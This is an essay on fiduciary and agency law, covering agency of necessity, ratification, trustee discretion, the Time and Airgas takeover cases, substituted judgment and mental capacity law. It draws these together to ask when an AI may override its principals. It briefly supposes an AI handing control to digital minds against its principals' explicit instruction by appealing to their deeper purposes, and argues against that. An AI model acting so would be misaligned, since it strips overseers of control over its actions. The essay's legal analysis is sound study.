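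Ships' captains are the classic case of agents who could not ask their principals for instructions. A captain in a foreign port might have had to wait months for a letter from the owner, so the law gave him unusual powers, which lawyers call agency of necessity. The 1860s code of Dakota Territory, in the North Dakota Legislature's *Civil Code*, set out these powers in detail.

Under the Dakota code, a captain needed stronger justification for more drastic actions. He could borrow money on the owner's credit if he needed it to complete the voyage and couldn't consult the owner "without injurious delay". He could do whatever the cargo's owners might have done to preserve it, but could sell it only if the voyage was beyond saving, no other ship could carry the goods to their destination, and the sale was otherwise absolutely necessary. He could sell a badly damaged ship, or one whose voyage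 had broken up, but only if necessary. Even so, he had to wait for instructions if he could get them through the "earliest use of ordinary means of communication".

Telephones have made this power much less important, since a captain can now usually call the owner. It could matter more again for an agent that works much faster than its principal. A program that trades shares could make thousands of decisions before its owner finished reading a message. But if the program can safely wait, there is time to ask. Section 2320 doesn't specify what happens when the agent itself causes the shortage of time. A court would have good reason to refuse the excuse in that case, because otherwise an agent could gain the power to disobey by putting off a phone call.

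Reported decisions that rest on section 2320 are hard to find. Two California cases about fruit involved some of the facts that the section covers, but the judges decided both on other grounds.

In *Cooper v. American Fruit Growers Inc* (1934), the owner of a pear orchard had an offer of $25 a ton for her crop, but her contract made American Fruit Growers her exclusive selling agent. On a Monday afternoon she asked the company either to accept the offer or to release her from the contract. She asked twice more on Tuesday, and her husband tried again at about noon on Wednesday. The company did nothing until perhaps Wednesday afternoon, by which time pear prices had fallen sharply, and it had to pay for her loss. Although time was short, the principal was available and was telling the agent what she wanted.

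The agent in *C. O. Bashaw Co. v. Wood & Stevens, Inc* (1925) had a better claim to an emergency. In August 1919, Wood & Stevens asked Herbert Gray's firm to send 574 boxes of prunes to London for sale, which the firm did without charge. A London buyer paid for the prunes before they arrived and then rejected them. Witnesses later described them as "fermenting" and "full of life". Gray travelled from New York to inspect them, and his firm took them back, arranged a refund and had the London agents try to resell them. This left the firm with a bill for $2,265.28.

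The trial judge found that Gray had faced a real necessity and had acted reasonably and in good faith. The appeal court upheld the award against Wood & Stevens, but relied on the authority they had given rather than on necessity. Gray's firm had reported the rejection to them, and they had told it to use its own judgment. It had also sent the prunes to London in its own name with their permission, which the court thought gave it power to change or cancel the sale.

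Putney wrote in *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency* that the agent's unusual authority ends when the emergency does. Once the client can be reached again, the art dealer who rescued her painting from the flood can't keep it in a place she dislikes. North Dakota's rules, quoted in a North Dakota State University guide to agency law, require an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed, and an agent who has just disobeyed an order has more reason than usual to tell the principal.

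### Approval afterwards

An agent who had no authority and no emergency may still escape liability if the principal approves later, which lawyers call ratification. Between principal and agent, ratification has the same effect as prior permission. But the principal must know what happened, and until she approves, the agent bears the risk, which can include bad luck. In another of the old textbook's examples, an agent told to ship goods by one route chooses another and has to pay when the goods are lost to an "Act of God", a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented.

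*Manufacturers Casualty Insurance Company v. Martin-lebreton Insurance Agency* (Hutcheson, 1957) concerned an agent that had counted on approval. A Philadelphia insurer's agency in New Orleans wanted to issue bonds that would make the insurer pay if a contractor named Geiger failed to finish his jobs. On 23 January 1951 the insurer authorised a bond for a $2,780 painting job. For another job, worth about $13,800, it asked the agency to report the competing bids and said it would then see what it could do.

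The next day the agency wrote that it assumed it could sign both bonds if necessary. It signed both the day after that. Five days later, the insurer telegraphed the agency an order not to sign the larger bond without authority. The agency replied that Geiger had won both contracts at once and had called early in the morning to ask for the bonds. It was sure the insurer would agree if it looked at the matter "from an objective point of view".

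The insurer didn't reply for more than six weeks. In the meantime it deposited the agency's cheque, which included its share of the fee for the bond. The insurer complained that the agency had lacked authority only after the agency warned in March that there would be a loss on the bond. Geiger defaulted and the insurer sued the agency.

The trial judge thought the agency had acted in good faith and the insurer had waited too long to object. The appeal court reversed his decision and sent the case back for trial. According to Hutcheson, the agency remained liable unless the insurer had knowingly adopted the bond as its own or had otherwise lost the right to complain. Failing to object immediately was not enough. Judge Rives dissented because he took the insurer's silence, together with the money it kept, as approval. He thought that principals also owe their agents honest dealing, and that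 the insurer should not have waited to object until it knew the bond would lose money.

Rives has a point that a principal who can stay silent indefinitely can keep an unauthorised deal if it makes money and disown it if it doesn't. He cited an older Louisiana case in which an agent was supposed to sell cotton in New Orleans but shipped it to Liverpool. The agent told the owners and offered to take the cotton himself at the New Orleans price. They waited a month before accepting, and by then news had arrived that the Liverpool price had fallen badly. The court treated their silence as consent to the shipment, so they had to bear the loss.

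Hutcheson and Rives disagreed about what counts as approval, but both looked for it in what the insurer had actually done. Neither asked whether a better-informed and more objective insurer would have approved of the bond, although that was roughly what the agency had predicted. A prediction that the principal will approve can be a good reason to ask for permission, but an agent who acts on it without authority risks his own money if the principal disagrees.

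### When interpretation becomes replacement

Purpose is an unreliable guide because every purpose serves a further one. The farmer wants to sell his calves so that he can pay for a new roof. He wants the roof so that his family will be comfortable, and he wants them to be comfortable so that they will be happy. If his neighbour may do anything that serves the sale, she can pay the entry fee, but if she may do anything that serves his family's happiness, she could give the calves away and book the family a holiday. She would then be appealing to something he really wants while ignoring almost all of his instruction.

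The law limits what an agent can justify by purpose mainly by keeping the agent close to the assigned job. Open Casebook gives the example of someone told to fix the brakes on a car. Nobody would take that instruction as authority to open a laboratory and develop a new kind of brake, even though the laboratory might eventually produce better brakes. California's *Civil Code section 2319* (Public.Law) lets an agent do what is "necessary or proper and usual, in the ordinary course of business" to achieve the purpose of the agency. An agent will therefore find it harder to claim that the purpose covers an unusual method.

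Two neighbouring sections, reprinted in Justia's *California Code*, deal with agents who rely on broad language. Under section 2321, an agent asked to look after an owner's horse business and sell two grey mares can't use the general phrase to claim higher powers than the specific instruction gives. Under section 2322, an authority in general terms, "however broad", doesn't let an agent define the scope of the agency. An agent who could choose which of the principal's purposes the job was meant to serve would come close to defining that scope.

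These limits work less well when an instruction is vague and the agent's job is large. A manager told to "make the company successful" has to decide, at least to some extent, what success means, so almost anything she does will involve a judgment about purposes. By Yudkowsky's measure of distance, she is probably still interpreting her instructions if a short explanation would win the principal's agreement, but if that would take years of education, she is replacing the principal's purpose with one she thinks is better.

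It also matters whether the principal has already considered the conflict. The instruction "Buy no more horses" leaves open what to do when one dies, but adding "even if one dies" settles the question. If the agent then buys a replacement because the owner loves exhibiting horses, the agent is relying on a purpose that the owner has already ranked below another. The AI that hands control to digital minds has the same difficulty if it appeals to its principals' deeper purposes, because they told it not to make that transfer.

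Even someone who gives careful instructions can fail to foresee some events. If a fire kills all but one of the owner's horses, "even if one dies" no longer clearly covers the situation. She may have been thinking of old age or an accident, and she may have a contract to bring six horses to the next show. The agent could reasonably argue for buying some horses, but would have a stronger case for calling her first.

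## The view that a fiduciary serves interests, even against wishes

A trustee's job is to do what is good for the beneficiary, within the terms of the trust. An agent who buys horses for someone can call to ask what that person wants, but a trustee who holds money for a three-year-old can't usefully ask her how to invest it. By sixteen she may have strong opinions about investing, but the trustee can listen to them and then do something else, and lawyers wouldn't call this disobedience.

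Suppose a man leaves £500,000 to trustees. His widow will receive the income for the rest of her life, and his two children will share the capital when she dies. The widow would like investments that pay a high income now, while the children would like ones that grow. If the trustees had to obey one side, they would often harm the other, so it helps if they take orders from neither.

The trustees' independence also protects beneficiaries from pressure. If the son could order the trustees to hand over money, a creditor or a persuasive new friend could obtain it through him. The money was also originally his father's. The father could have spent it all or left it to charity, but he left it to his family on the condition that people he trusted would make certain decisions about it.

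These arguments are strongest for children, people who can't manage money, and groups whose interests conflict. They are weaker when the only beneficiary is a competent adult, because nobody else's interests need protecting. The trustees can then only be protecting him from himself or enforcing a dead man's wishes against him. English and American courts disagree about whether that is enough to justify overriding his wishes.

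### Where a trustee's discretion comes from

A settlor can tell trustees exactly what to do, such as pay a niece £1,000 every January, and they must do it. The settlor can also let them decide who gets money, how much and when. This freedom to decide, which lawyers call discretion, belongs to the office of trustee rather than to the person who holds it. In *Whishaw and Another v Stephens and Others* (1968), the House of Lords explained that the settlor gives such a power to "the trustees as such", so their successors can use it too.

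Courts are reluctant to second-guess these decisions. In *Gisborne v Gisborne* (1877), the trustees could decide how much money to pay out. Lord Cairns said that the court would not even express an opinion on whether they had used this power wisely, because the trustees were the judges of the amount. A disappointed beneficiary can't normally win by proving that the trustees chose badly. Courts mainly consider whose decision it was, which is also why the Illinois barley merchants couldn't escape liability by proving that they had made a good choice.

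Beneficiaries can't take over a trustee's decision even when they all agree. In *In Re Brockbank* (1948), the beneficiaries claimed that, because they all agreed, they could make the existing trustees appoint a new trustee of their choice. Mr Justice Vaisey replied that the power to choose was discretionary, and that it would no longer exist if its use could be "dictated by others". The beneficiaries could have agreed to end the trust and set up another with a trustee they liked, but they couldn't keep the old trust and run it themselves.

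Parliament softened this result in 1996. Beneficiaries can now often direct the appointment of a trustee if they are all adults with legal capacity and are together entitled to the whole property. A single beneficiary can still prevent this. In Oxford University Press's model answers for law students, George is both a trustee and a beneficiary, and he lacks legal capacity. Since he can't join in, the other beneficiaries are in much the same position as the ones Vaisey turned away. Even beneficiaries who can choose a trustee don't gain the power to tell the trustee how to use his discretion.

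Some people who hope to benefit from a trust have fewer rights still. If trustees *may* give money to the settlor's children but don't have to, the children have no right to the money. In *Massively discretionary trusts* (2019), the law professor Lionel Smith compares them to someone named in the will of a man who is still alive. If Albert's will leaves his house to Brenda, she may inherit it one day, but she can't insist that he look after it. Smith quotes a 1974 judgment under which such a child can require the trustees to consider giving her something, but can't require them to give it. If they refuse to consider it, the court may replace them.

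### What courts still check

Trustees with "absolute" discretion must still act in good faith, so they can't use it to reward a friend or punish a beneficiary who has annoyed them. They must also consider what is relevant. A Court of Appeal judgment, available on BAILII, quotes a test from a 1990 pension case. Under that test, a court would interfere if trustees had overlooked something they ought to have considered and would clearly have acted differently had they considered it.

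The trustees in *Sieff v Fox* (High Court, 2005) looked after property for the Duke of Bedford's family, including a collection of valuable objects at Woburn Abbey. In 2001 they wanted to move much of it into another family trust, partly because the new trust could benefit Lord Howland's baby daughter, whereas the old one mostly favoured males. Their solicitor wrongly advised them that no capital gains tax would be due. The bill on about £8 million of objects came to around £1 million.

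She had also missed a problem with Lord Howland's plan to move into the Abbey. He would be living among things he had just given away, and he might have to pay about £40,000 a year to use them to avoid the risk of further tax on his death. The trustees all said they would not have gone ahead if they had known. The judge believed them and set the transfer aside.

Lawyers disagreed about how readily courts should undo trustees' mistaken decisions. *In Defence of the Rule in Re Hastings-Bass* describes a "strong" version of the rule, under which a court would undo any decision that failed to achieve what the trustees intended, even if they had done nothing wrong. The UK Supreme Court rejected that version in *Pitt v Holt* (2013), holding that a mistake is not enough and the trustees must have breached a duty. Trustees who reasonably follow professional advice usually haven't breached one, even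 if the advice is bad.

Trustees must also use a power for the purpose the settlor gave it for. Suppose they can divide a fund among the grandchildren, and they give it all to one grandson because he has promised to pass half to his uncle, who isn't a beneficiary. The wording of the power allows the payment, but the trustees are using the power to benefit someone the settlor left out. Lawyers call this a fraud on a power, although the trustees needn't be dishonest in the ordinary sense. They may sincerely think the uncle deserves the money more than any of the grandchildren.

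Trustees can ask a court to approve an especially important decision in advance. Law Journals reports a case in which the people seeking approval argued that a reasonable body of trustees could have reached the decision, that the trustees had considered "all and only relevant matters", and that no conflict of interest had tainted it. These arguments did not require the court to find that the decision was the best available. People who might lose from a decision also get a hearing. In *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn* (2026), one defendant represented them, and her barrister argued against approval.

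### The miners' pension fund

Trustees who can decide what is good for their beneficiaries might be tempted to follow their own moral or political views. *Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984) is the best-known English case on this. The pension fund of the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines, had about £3 billion and ten trustees, five chosen by the Board and five by the National Union of Mineworkers, including the union's leader, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees wanted the fund to stop buying overseas investments, gradually sell the ones it had, and withdraw from industries that competed with coal. The Board's trustees went to court.

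The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against the union. He said that because the trust existed to provide pensions, the beneficiaries' best interests were "normally their best financial interests". He concluded that Scargill and his colleagues were trying to carry out union policy, despite what they said about the good of the members. A prosperous coal industry might help working miners, but it would do little for a retired miner's widow, who needed the fund to earn enough to pay her.

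Megarry's rule applies to any cause. Trustees who object strongly to alcohol, tobacco, weapons or (in 1984) South Africa can avoid them when investing their own money, but they can't turn down a better investment for the trust because of those views. Megarry thought that trustees might even have to act dishonourably, though not illegally. He cited a 1950 case in which trustees had informally agreed to sell land to a Mrs Simpson for £6,142, then felt honour-bound to refuse a beneficiary's offer of £6,500. The court stopped the sale to Mrs Simpson because it would have cost the beneficiaries money.

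Megarry allowed for an exception. He considered a trust whose actual and potential beneficiaries are all adults with very strict moral views, who condemn drink, tobacco, popular entertainment and weapons. They might prefer a smaller income to a larger one from companies they consider evil, and he accepted that the smaller income could then be for their benefit. He expected such cases to be very rare, and anyone who claimed to have found one would have a heavy burden of proof.

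This exception weakens the contrast between interests and wishes, since what people care about can be part of what is good for them. But the beneficiaries in Megarry's example already hold these views. He didn't suggest that trustees could avoid tobacco shares because the beneficiaries would come to disapprove of smoking if they thought about it long enough.

Megarry also said that trustees who make a decision for entirely wrong reasons would not be liable if good reasons for it later turned up, because "the decision itself was right". That seems to conflict with the rule against using a power for an improper purpose. Perhaps he meant only that the trustees wouldn't have to pay compensation, since a sound decision has cost the beneficiaries nothing.

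Critics have attacked the judgment, and *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* reports that some see no legal basis for it. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, said that pension trustees could consider non-financial factors if they had good reason to think that members shared their concern and if the decision didn't risk significant financial harm. This gives more weight to what members actually want than Megarry did, but trustees still can't rely on their own convictions alone.

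Charities have more freedom because they exist to serve a purpose. In *Butler-Sloss* (2022), the High Court allowed two charities to exclude investments they considered incompatible with the Paris Agreement on climate change. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* notes that the policy risked lower returns and that the ruling gave charity trustees more room for ethical considerations than lawyers had thought they had. The judge, quoted in the UK government's *Government response*, said that trustees who properly balance the relevant factors can't be criticised merely because a court might have decided differently. But protecting the environment was among these charities' main purposes, and the trustees of a miners' pension fund couldn't have adopted that purpose merely because they admired it.

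### Two young men who didn't want to wait

Richard Wright died in March 1832 and left £2,000 of East India Company stock to trustees for his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier. The trustees were to reinvest the dividends until Vautier was twenty-five and then give him everything. In March 1841 Vautier turned twenty-one, which made him legally an adult. He was about to marry and wanted to go into business, so he asked for the stock immediately.

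Other members of the family, who were due to share the rest of Wright's estate, objected. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), they argued before the High Court of Chancery that Vautier had no right to the stock unless he reached twenty-five, so it would go to them if he died before then. The Lord Chancellor held that the stock already belonged to Vautier, because Wright had separated it from the rest of his estate at once and hadn't named anyone to receive it if Vautier died young. The court ordered the trustees to transfer it to him on proof that he was twenty-one.

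Wright had clearly wanted Vautier to wait, but English law treats the delay as imposed for Vautier's own benefit, so he could decline it once he was an adult. Courts later applied this principle to groups. If all the beneficiaries are adults with legal capacity, are together entitled to everything, and agree, they can end the trust whatever the settlor intended or the trustees think.

Adelbert Claflin made a similar request in Massachusetts nearly fifty years later. His father's will left a third of some property to trustees for him. They were to pay him $10,000 at twenty-one, another $10,000 at twenty-five and the rest at thirty. He received the first payment, and before he was twenty-five he sued for everything else. According to OpenJurist's *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), his mother and brother admitted that his share was entirely his.

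An English court would probably have given Adelbert the money. Justice Field, who wrote the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion in *Claflin v. Claflin*, knew the English cases but declined to follow them. He thought a man could attach any restrictions he liked to a gift of his property, unless they broke a rule of law or offended public policy. These restrictions also served a purpose, because Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while the trustees held it.

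The restrictions didn't protect Adelbert very well, because he could sell his right to the future payments and his creditors could take it to pay his debts. Field accepted this but replied that a father's restrictions can still be enforced even if he could have imposed more. His court had ended other trusts early when their purpose was complete or there was no good reason to continue them. But nothing had happened here that the father hadn't foreseen. He had expected his son to want the money in his early twenties, and had told the trustees not to pay.

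Under the English rule, Vautier can spend the money because it is his and nobody else has any claim to it. It would be odd for him to need a dead relative's permission. The American rule follows the terms of the gift, and Claflin's father never offered him the whole sum at twenty-one. An English settlor can often get the American result by giving someone else a stake, so the practical difference is smaller than it looks. For example, if Wright had left the stock to a cousin in the event that Vautier died before twenty-five, Vautier couldn't have ended the trust alone.

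The courts disagreed about whether the beneficiary or the settlor should prevail, but neither left the decision to the trustees. Vautier's trustees had to pay him at twenty-one and Claflin's had to make him wait, whatever they thought of his ability to manage money. In *Young v. Snow* (1897, text from Counsel Stack), which followed the Claflin decision, the trustee gave a "kind of qualified assent" to ending a twenty-year trust early, but the court still refused.

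### Beneficiaries who don't exist yet

The beneficiaries of an English trust can end it only if all of them agree, and some may not have been born. Suppose a trust pays its income to Ruth for life, after which her children will share the capital. Ruth and her two adult children all want to divide the money now. But Ruth might have another child, who would be entitled to a share and can't yet agree to give it up.

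For a long time, judges could do little about this. In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), reprinted on BAILII, the House of Lords held that courts had no general power to rewrite a trust on behalf of children and unborn people just because the change would benefit them. Lord Simonds described the courts' power as "a creature of gradual growth" and was unwilling to extend it that far.

Parliament responded with the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, which lets a court agree to a change on behalf of children, adults who lack capacity, unborn people, and some people who might become beneficiaries later, such as a future spouse. With one narrow exception, the judge must find that the change would benefit the people the court is agreeing for. Ruth's family would therefore have to provide for any future children before dividing the money. They might set some of it aside, or buy insurance that would pay out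 if Ruth had another child.

The benefit doesn't have to be financial. Megarry cited a case from the 1960s, *In re T's Settlement Trusts*, about a girl who was nearly twenty-one and irresponsible with money. The judge was willing to approve a delay in handing over her fortune because she would benefit from not having it yet. If the family had waited until after she turned twenty-one, they would have needed her consent. The Act doesn't let a court consent on behalf of a competent adult who refuses, even if refusing is foolish.

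A trust deed can sometimes let trustees act in a way that in effect eliminates the interests of beneficiaries who are children or not yet born. In a 2024 judgment published by the National Archives, the court decided that a trustee could lawfully do this. The judge later wrote out his reasons so that those beneficiaries could one day learn why he had decided against them.

An unborn child has no wishes to follow, so someone has to consider her interests instead. This is the easiest case for the view that a fiduciary should serve interests, but it doesn't justify overriding a person who is present and objects.

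### Trusts the settlor can take back

American families often use revocable trusts, which the person who creates the trust (the settlor) can cancel or change. Suppose a widow transfers her savings to a bank as trustee. The bank will pay her the income while she lives and give the rest to her nephew when she dies, but she can revoke the trust whenever she likes.

Under Section 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, the trustee of a revocable trust owes its duties exclusively to the settlor, the person who created the trust. Suppose a woman creates such a trust for her nephew, with a bank as trustee. She controls the nephew's rights. If she tells the bank to sell the trust's government bonds and buy shares in a friend's restaurant, the bank can warn her, but the nephew can't insist that it refuse. She could cancel the trust and buy the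 shares herself, so it would make little sense to let the bank overrule her.

Until she dies, this arrangement is very close to agency. Her death would end an agent's authority, but the trust continues and becomes irrevocable. The bank then owes its duties to the nephew and must follow the terms she left. Some states make a similar change earlier, if she loses the capacity to revoke the trust.

Her death may not change the bank's staff or its opinion of restaurants. The bank becomes more independent because she can no longer give it orders, and she chose terms that would continue without her.

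### Directors who refused a majority

Company directors have a similar independence from shareholders, who are usually competent adults and often know a lot about money. In 1989, the publisher Time agreed to merge with the film and music company Warner. Paramount, a rival, then offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash, and later $200. Both offers were far above the market price before the bid, and many shareholders would have liked to accept. Time's directors thought the Warner deal was better for the company in the long run. They changed it from an exchange of shares, which needed a shareholder vote, to a purchase with borrowed money, which didn't.

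In *Paramount v. Time*, the Delaware courts held that directors don't have to abandon a considered strategy just because a majority of shareholders would prefer a quick profit. Delaware law gives directors the power to manage the company, and the judges held that this includes choosing how far ahead to plan.

*Air Products v. Airgas* (2011) went further. Air Products had pursued Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, for more than a year and raised its offer to $70 a share. The Airgas board insisted the company was worth at least $78 a share. It kept a "poison pill" in place, a plan that would make a takeover ruinously expensive by letting all shareholders except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. Without the pill, a majority of shareholders might well have sold.

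Chancellor William Chandler doubted that the board still needed the pill, since the shareholders had had plenty of time and information to decide for themselves. But he thought higher-court decisions, including the one about Time, required him to uphold it because the board had honestly and reasonably concluded that the price was too low. Even the three directors Air Products had got elected agreed after taking advice.

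Four years later another company agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share. This makes the directors look wise, although share prices in general had also risen a lot. Chandler couldn't have known about the later deal. He asked whether the directors had investigated properly and responded reasonably, much as an English judge would with trustees.

The shareholders could still replace the directors, but Airgas's rules put only a third of the board up for election each year, so replacing a majority would take two annual meetings. People who bought Airgas shares were buying into a company with those rules.

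### Where the power to defy comes from

Trustees and directors can therefore refuse the wishes of the people whose interests they serve, sometimes for years and at great expense. Trustees get this power from a will or trust deed, and directors get it from company law and the company's own rules. Good judgment doesn't give them the power, although settlors choose trustees partly for their judgment and courts expect them to use it carefully.

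Those terms also set its limits. The father's will let the trustees refuse Adelbert the money only until he was thirty. A family friend who was a far better judge of young men than the trustees, and who thought Adelbert too immature to have the money even at thirty, could only have told him so. Likewise, an AI would have to show that someone had given it a trustee's freedom to overrule people, and being right about what is good for them wouldn't be enough.

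## The view that a fiduciary decides as the person would have decided

A daughter choosing a nursing home for her father, who has severe dementia, could pick the one with the best care or the one he would have picked, which might be a shabby one near the racecourse. Lawyers call the second approach substituted judgment, in which the decision-maker tries to decide as the person would have if able.

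This answer is the closest of the four to following someone's extrapolated values. The father makes no actual choice, so his daughter has to rely on a model of him.

### Lord Eldon's guess

*Tipping the Scales*, a Boston College Law Review article, traces the doctrine to English judges who wanted to make gifts from the estates of people who couldn't make gifts themselves. It cites an early case, *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), about a mentally incapable man named Hinde who had a considerable estate. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, had to decide whether some of the money could support relatives whom Hinde had no legal duty to maintain.

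Eldon allowed it, though he didn't think the relatives had any right to the money. He reasoned that the court should be willing to do for Hinde's benefit what Hinde would probably have done himself, and that it would hardly be good for Hinde to have his close family begging. Eldon was relying on both Hinde's interests and a guess about his choices, and he didn't need to separate them because both supported the same decision.

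His successors were less comfortable with the guess. In *In re Blair*, Lord Cottenham approved payments for the education and support of a man's two nephews. The man's income was three times what his own care cost, nobody expected him to recover, and his niece, the only other next of kin, agreed to the payments. Cottenham still doubted that the court had the power to approve them, and thought it should be very cautious in doing so.

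American courts later extended the doctrine from money to medicine, and a Kentucky court applied it to an organ donation. The Massachusetts case *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) was a hard case for it. Joseph Saikewicz was sixty-seven and had leukaemia, and a profound intellectual disability had always left him unable to make medical decisions. Chemotherapy might have extended his life by some months, and most people in his position choose it. But he wouldn't have understood why strangers were making him ill, and staff might have had to restrain him.

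The court approved withholding the treatment. It asked what Saikewicz would have chosen if he were competent and took into account that he was in fact incompetent. It is hard to know what this means, because Saikewicz had never been competent, whereas Hinde had presumably shown some affection for his family before he became ill. In *Matter of Storar* (1981), New York's highest court compared this kind of question to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer, and refused to ask it about another man who had never been competent.

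The New York judges seem right about this. The Massachusetts court may have decided humanely, but it mainly considered how the treatment would feel to Saikewicz, which is a question about his interests.

### What he wanted, would want and might want if he were wiser

Suppose Tom has had a stroke and can't communicate, and his daughter must decide whether he should have a feeding tube. She could try to find out at least three things.

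She could ask what Tom *did want*. Perhaps he told her last year that he never wanted a feeding tube. This question is about the past, and she may be able to answer it from documents or witnesses.

Tom's daughter could ask what he *would want if able to decide*. Tom may have been imagining a coma, but he is awake and seems to enjoy music. She has to apply his values to facts he never considered. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) reports that the philosopher Daniel Brudney calls this the "Hypothetical Question", and that most clinical ethicists have asked some version of it.

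Or she could ask what he would want *if he were wiser or morally better*. She may think Tom was always too proud to accept help and that a humbler Tom would want the tube. She is then correcting his values as well as applying them. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this kind of correction.

Courts often require strong evidence of what the person wanted. After a truck accident, Robert Wendland was conscious but couldn't speak or make his own decisions. His wife asked to stop his tube feeding and said he had told the family that he wouldn't want to live like that. His mother objected. In *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that his wife needed clear and convincing evidence that stopping either matched his wishes or was in his best interest. The court found that his informal remarks weren't specific enough. Its rule applied to conscious patients who weren't terminally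 ill and hadn't left formal instructions or chosen a decision-maker.

In *Re D(J)* (1982), the English judge Sir Robert Megarry went further towards asking what an improved version of the person would decide. He had to approve a will for a woman who could no longer make one. He imagined her in a brief lucid interval, remembering her past, knowing that she would soon relapse, and advised by a competent solicitor. He said the will should be the one she would then have made, "acting reasonably".

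Megarry was extrapolating, because he imagined the woman with more knowledge and better advice than she really had. He was also willing to ignore likes and dislikes that were beyond reason. But he insisted on imagining the actual woman rather than an ideal one, so she would keep her strong affections, her grudges, and her religious and political views. If she had always preferred her church to her children, he couldn't assume that she would favor her children during a lucid interval.

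None of these courts allowed a decision-maker to replace a person's values with better ones. Megarry's "acting reasonably" standard comes closest, but it allows only minor departures from the person's values.

### Three modern standards

Modern laws differ on how much weight to give the person's own views. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to act in that person's best interests. To determine those interests, the decision-maker must consider under section 4 the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote down while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence the person's decision if they had capacity. The Act doesn't rank these against medical or financial considerations.

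The UK Supreme Court explained the test in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James had been in hospital for months with serious infections and organ problems. The hospital wanted permission to withhold some treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family thought he would want to keep fighting. The trial judge refused permission, partly because James still enjoyed seeing his family. The Court of Appeal reversed him, and James died soon afterwards.

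Lady Hale, giving the Supreme Court's judgment, said that decision-makers should try to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude would be. She disagreed with the suggestion in the Court of Appeal that the test was what a reasonable patient would think, rather than what James himself would think. But she said his wishes wouldn't necessarily prevail, because "we cannot always have what we want". She thought the Court of Appeal had reached the right result, because James's condition had become much worse by the time it decided.

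This still differs from substituted judgment. In *In re P* (2009), a High Court judge said that a competent person is free to make an unwise decision, but someone deciding for someone else shouldn't deliberately make one just because that person would have. Under pure substituted judgment, that is reason enough, so Tom's daughter should spend his savings on a racehorse if he would have.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many American states have adopted, covers people who manage someone's property under a written authority, which normally continues if the principal loses capacity. Under section 114, the agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known" and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. If a woman has always paid her grandson's university fees and her agent knows that she expects to continue, the agent should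 pay them, even though stopping would leave her richer.

The drafters described this as a preference for substituted judgment, but it is narrower than Lord Eldon's version. If the agent doesn't know what the woman expected, section 114 requires him to act in her best interest rather than work out what she would have expected.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has produced a more radical standard. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention says that if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests. For Tom, that would mean studying his gestures, his habits and what he had told people, and acting on the most convincing interpretation of them.

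The committee doesn't see this as overruling anyone. It wants governments to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options and the person decides. Its general comments aren't binding, and most countries haven't made this change. A person's will can also be hard to identify when their signals conflict. If a man with dementia asks every morning to go home and every afternoon to stay, somebody has to choose which request to treat as his will.

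All three standards permit some guesswork about what a person would choose, but the guess is about the person as they actually are. For example, in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), an English case under the 2005 Act, a seventy-three-year-old man who had a long history of schizophrenia and heard the voices of angels refused to let surgeons amputate his infected foot, although he would probably die without the operation. The judge decided that the man lacked capacity, but refused to authorise the operation. He didn't think it made sense to ask what the man would want without his illness and unusual beliefs, and compared this to imagining "an unmusical Mozart".

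### The capacity threshold

A doctor who thinks a patient is making a terrible mistake can't use the 2005 Act to make the decision for her unless she lacks capacity. The Act presumes that adults have capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise must prove that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision alone doesn't prove that she lacks capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. If she is likely to recover capacity and the decision can safely wait, it should usually wait.

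*King's College Hospital v C* (2015) concerned a woman whose kidneys were failing after a suicide attempt. Her doctors thought she would probably recover well with dialysis, but she refused it. She feared growing old and poor, and said she had lost her "sparkle". The judge accepted that many people might consider her decision "unreasonable, illogical or even immoral", but held that this did not prove that she lacked capacity, and that she could refuse.

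If the test were whether a wiser or kinder version of the woman would have accepted dialysis, the hospital might well have won. Under the Act, her best interests become the test only after someone has proved that she can't decide.

The threshold also doesn't rise with the helper's ability. A surgeon knows far more about kidneys than her patients do, but they don't lose capacity because of that. Under this test, an AI that understood everything better than its principals would have no better claim to decide for them.

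Section 114 doesn't let agents override a competent principal either, because she can tell the agent what she expects or cancel the power. The UN committee objects to the threshold as discriminatory, because it takes away people's legal power to decide if they fail a test of mental ability. The committee's approach would protect present wishes more than English law does.

Dementia creates a harder problem, because a person who lacks capacity may still have strong wishes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, who had dementia but seemed to be one of the happiest people her visitor had known. He thought that if she had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, doctors should respect it, because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied that doctors should protect the woman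 as she is now, who enjoys her life and no longer understands why she refused treatment.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) raises the same difficulty. A person with late-stage dementia won't recover and appreciate that someone followed her earlier values, and some philosophers think she may no longer be the same person. She also can't argue with her surrogate about which of her selves to obey, as Parfit's Russian nobleman could with his wife.

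### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgment is more attractive if the people who know a patient can predict what he would choose. Because researchers usually can't check this with incapacitated patients, they describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide and ask which treatments they would want. They separately ask those people's relatives or chosen representatives to predict the answers.

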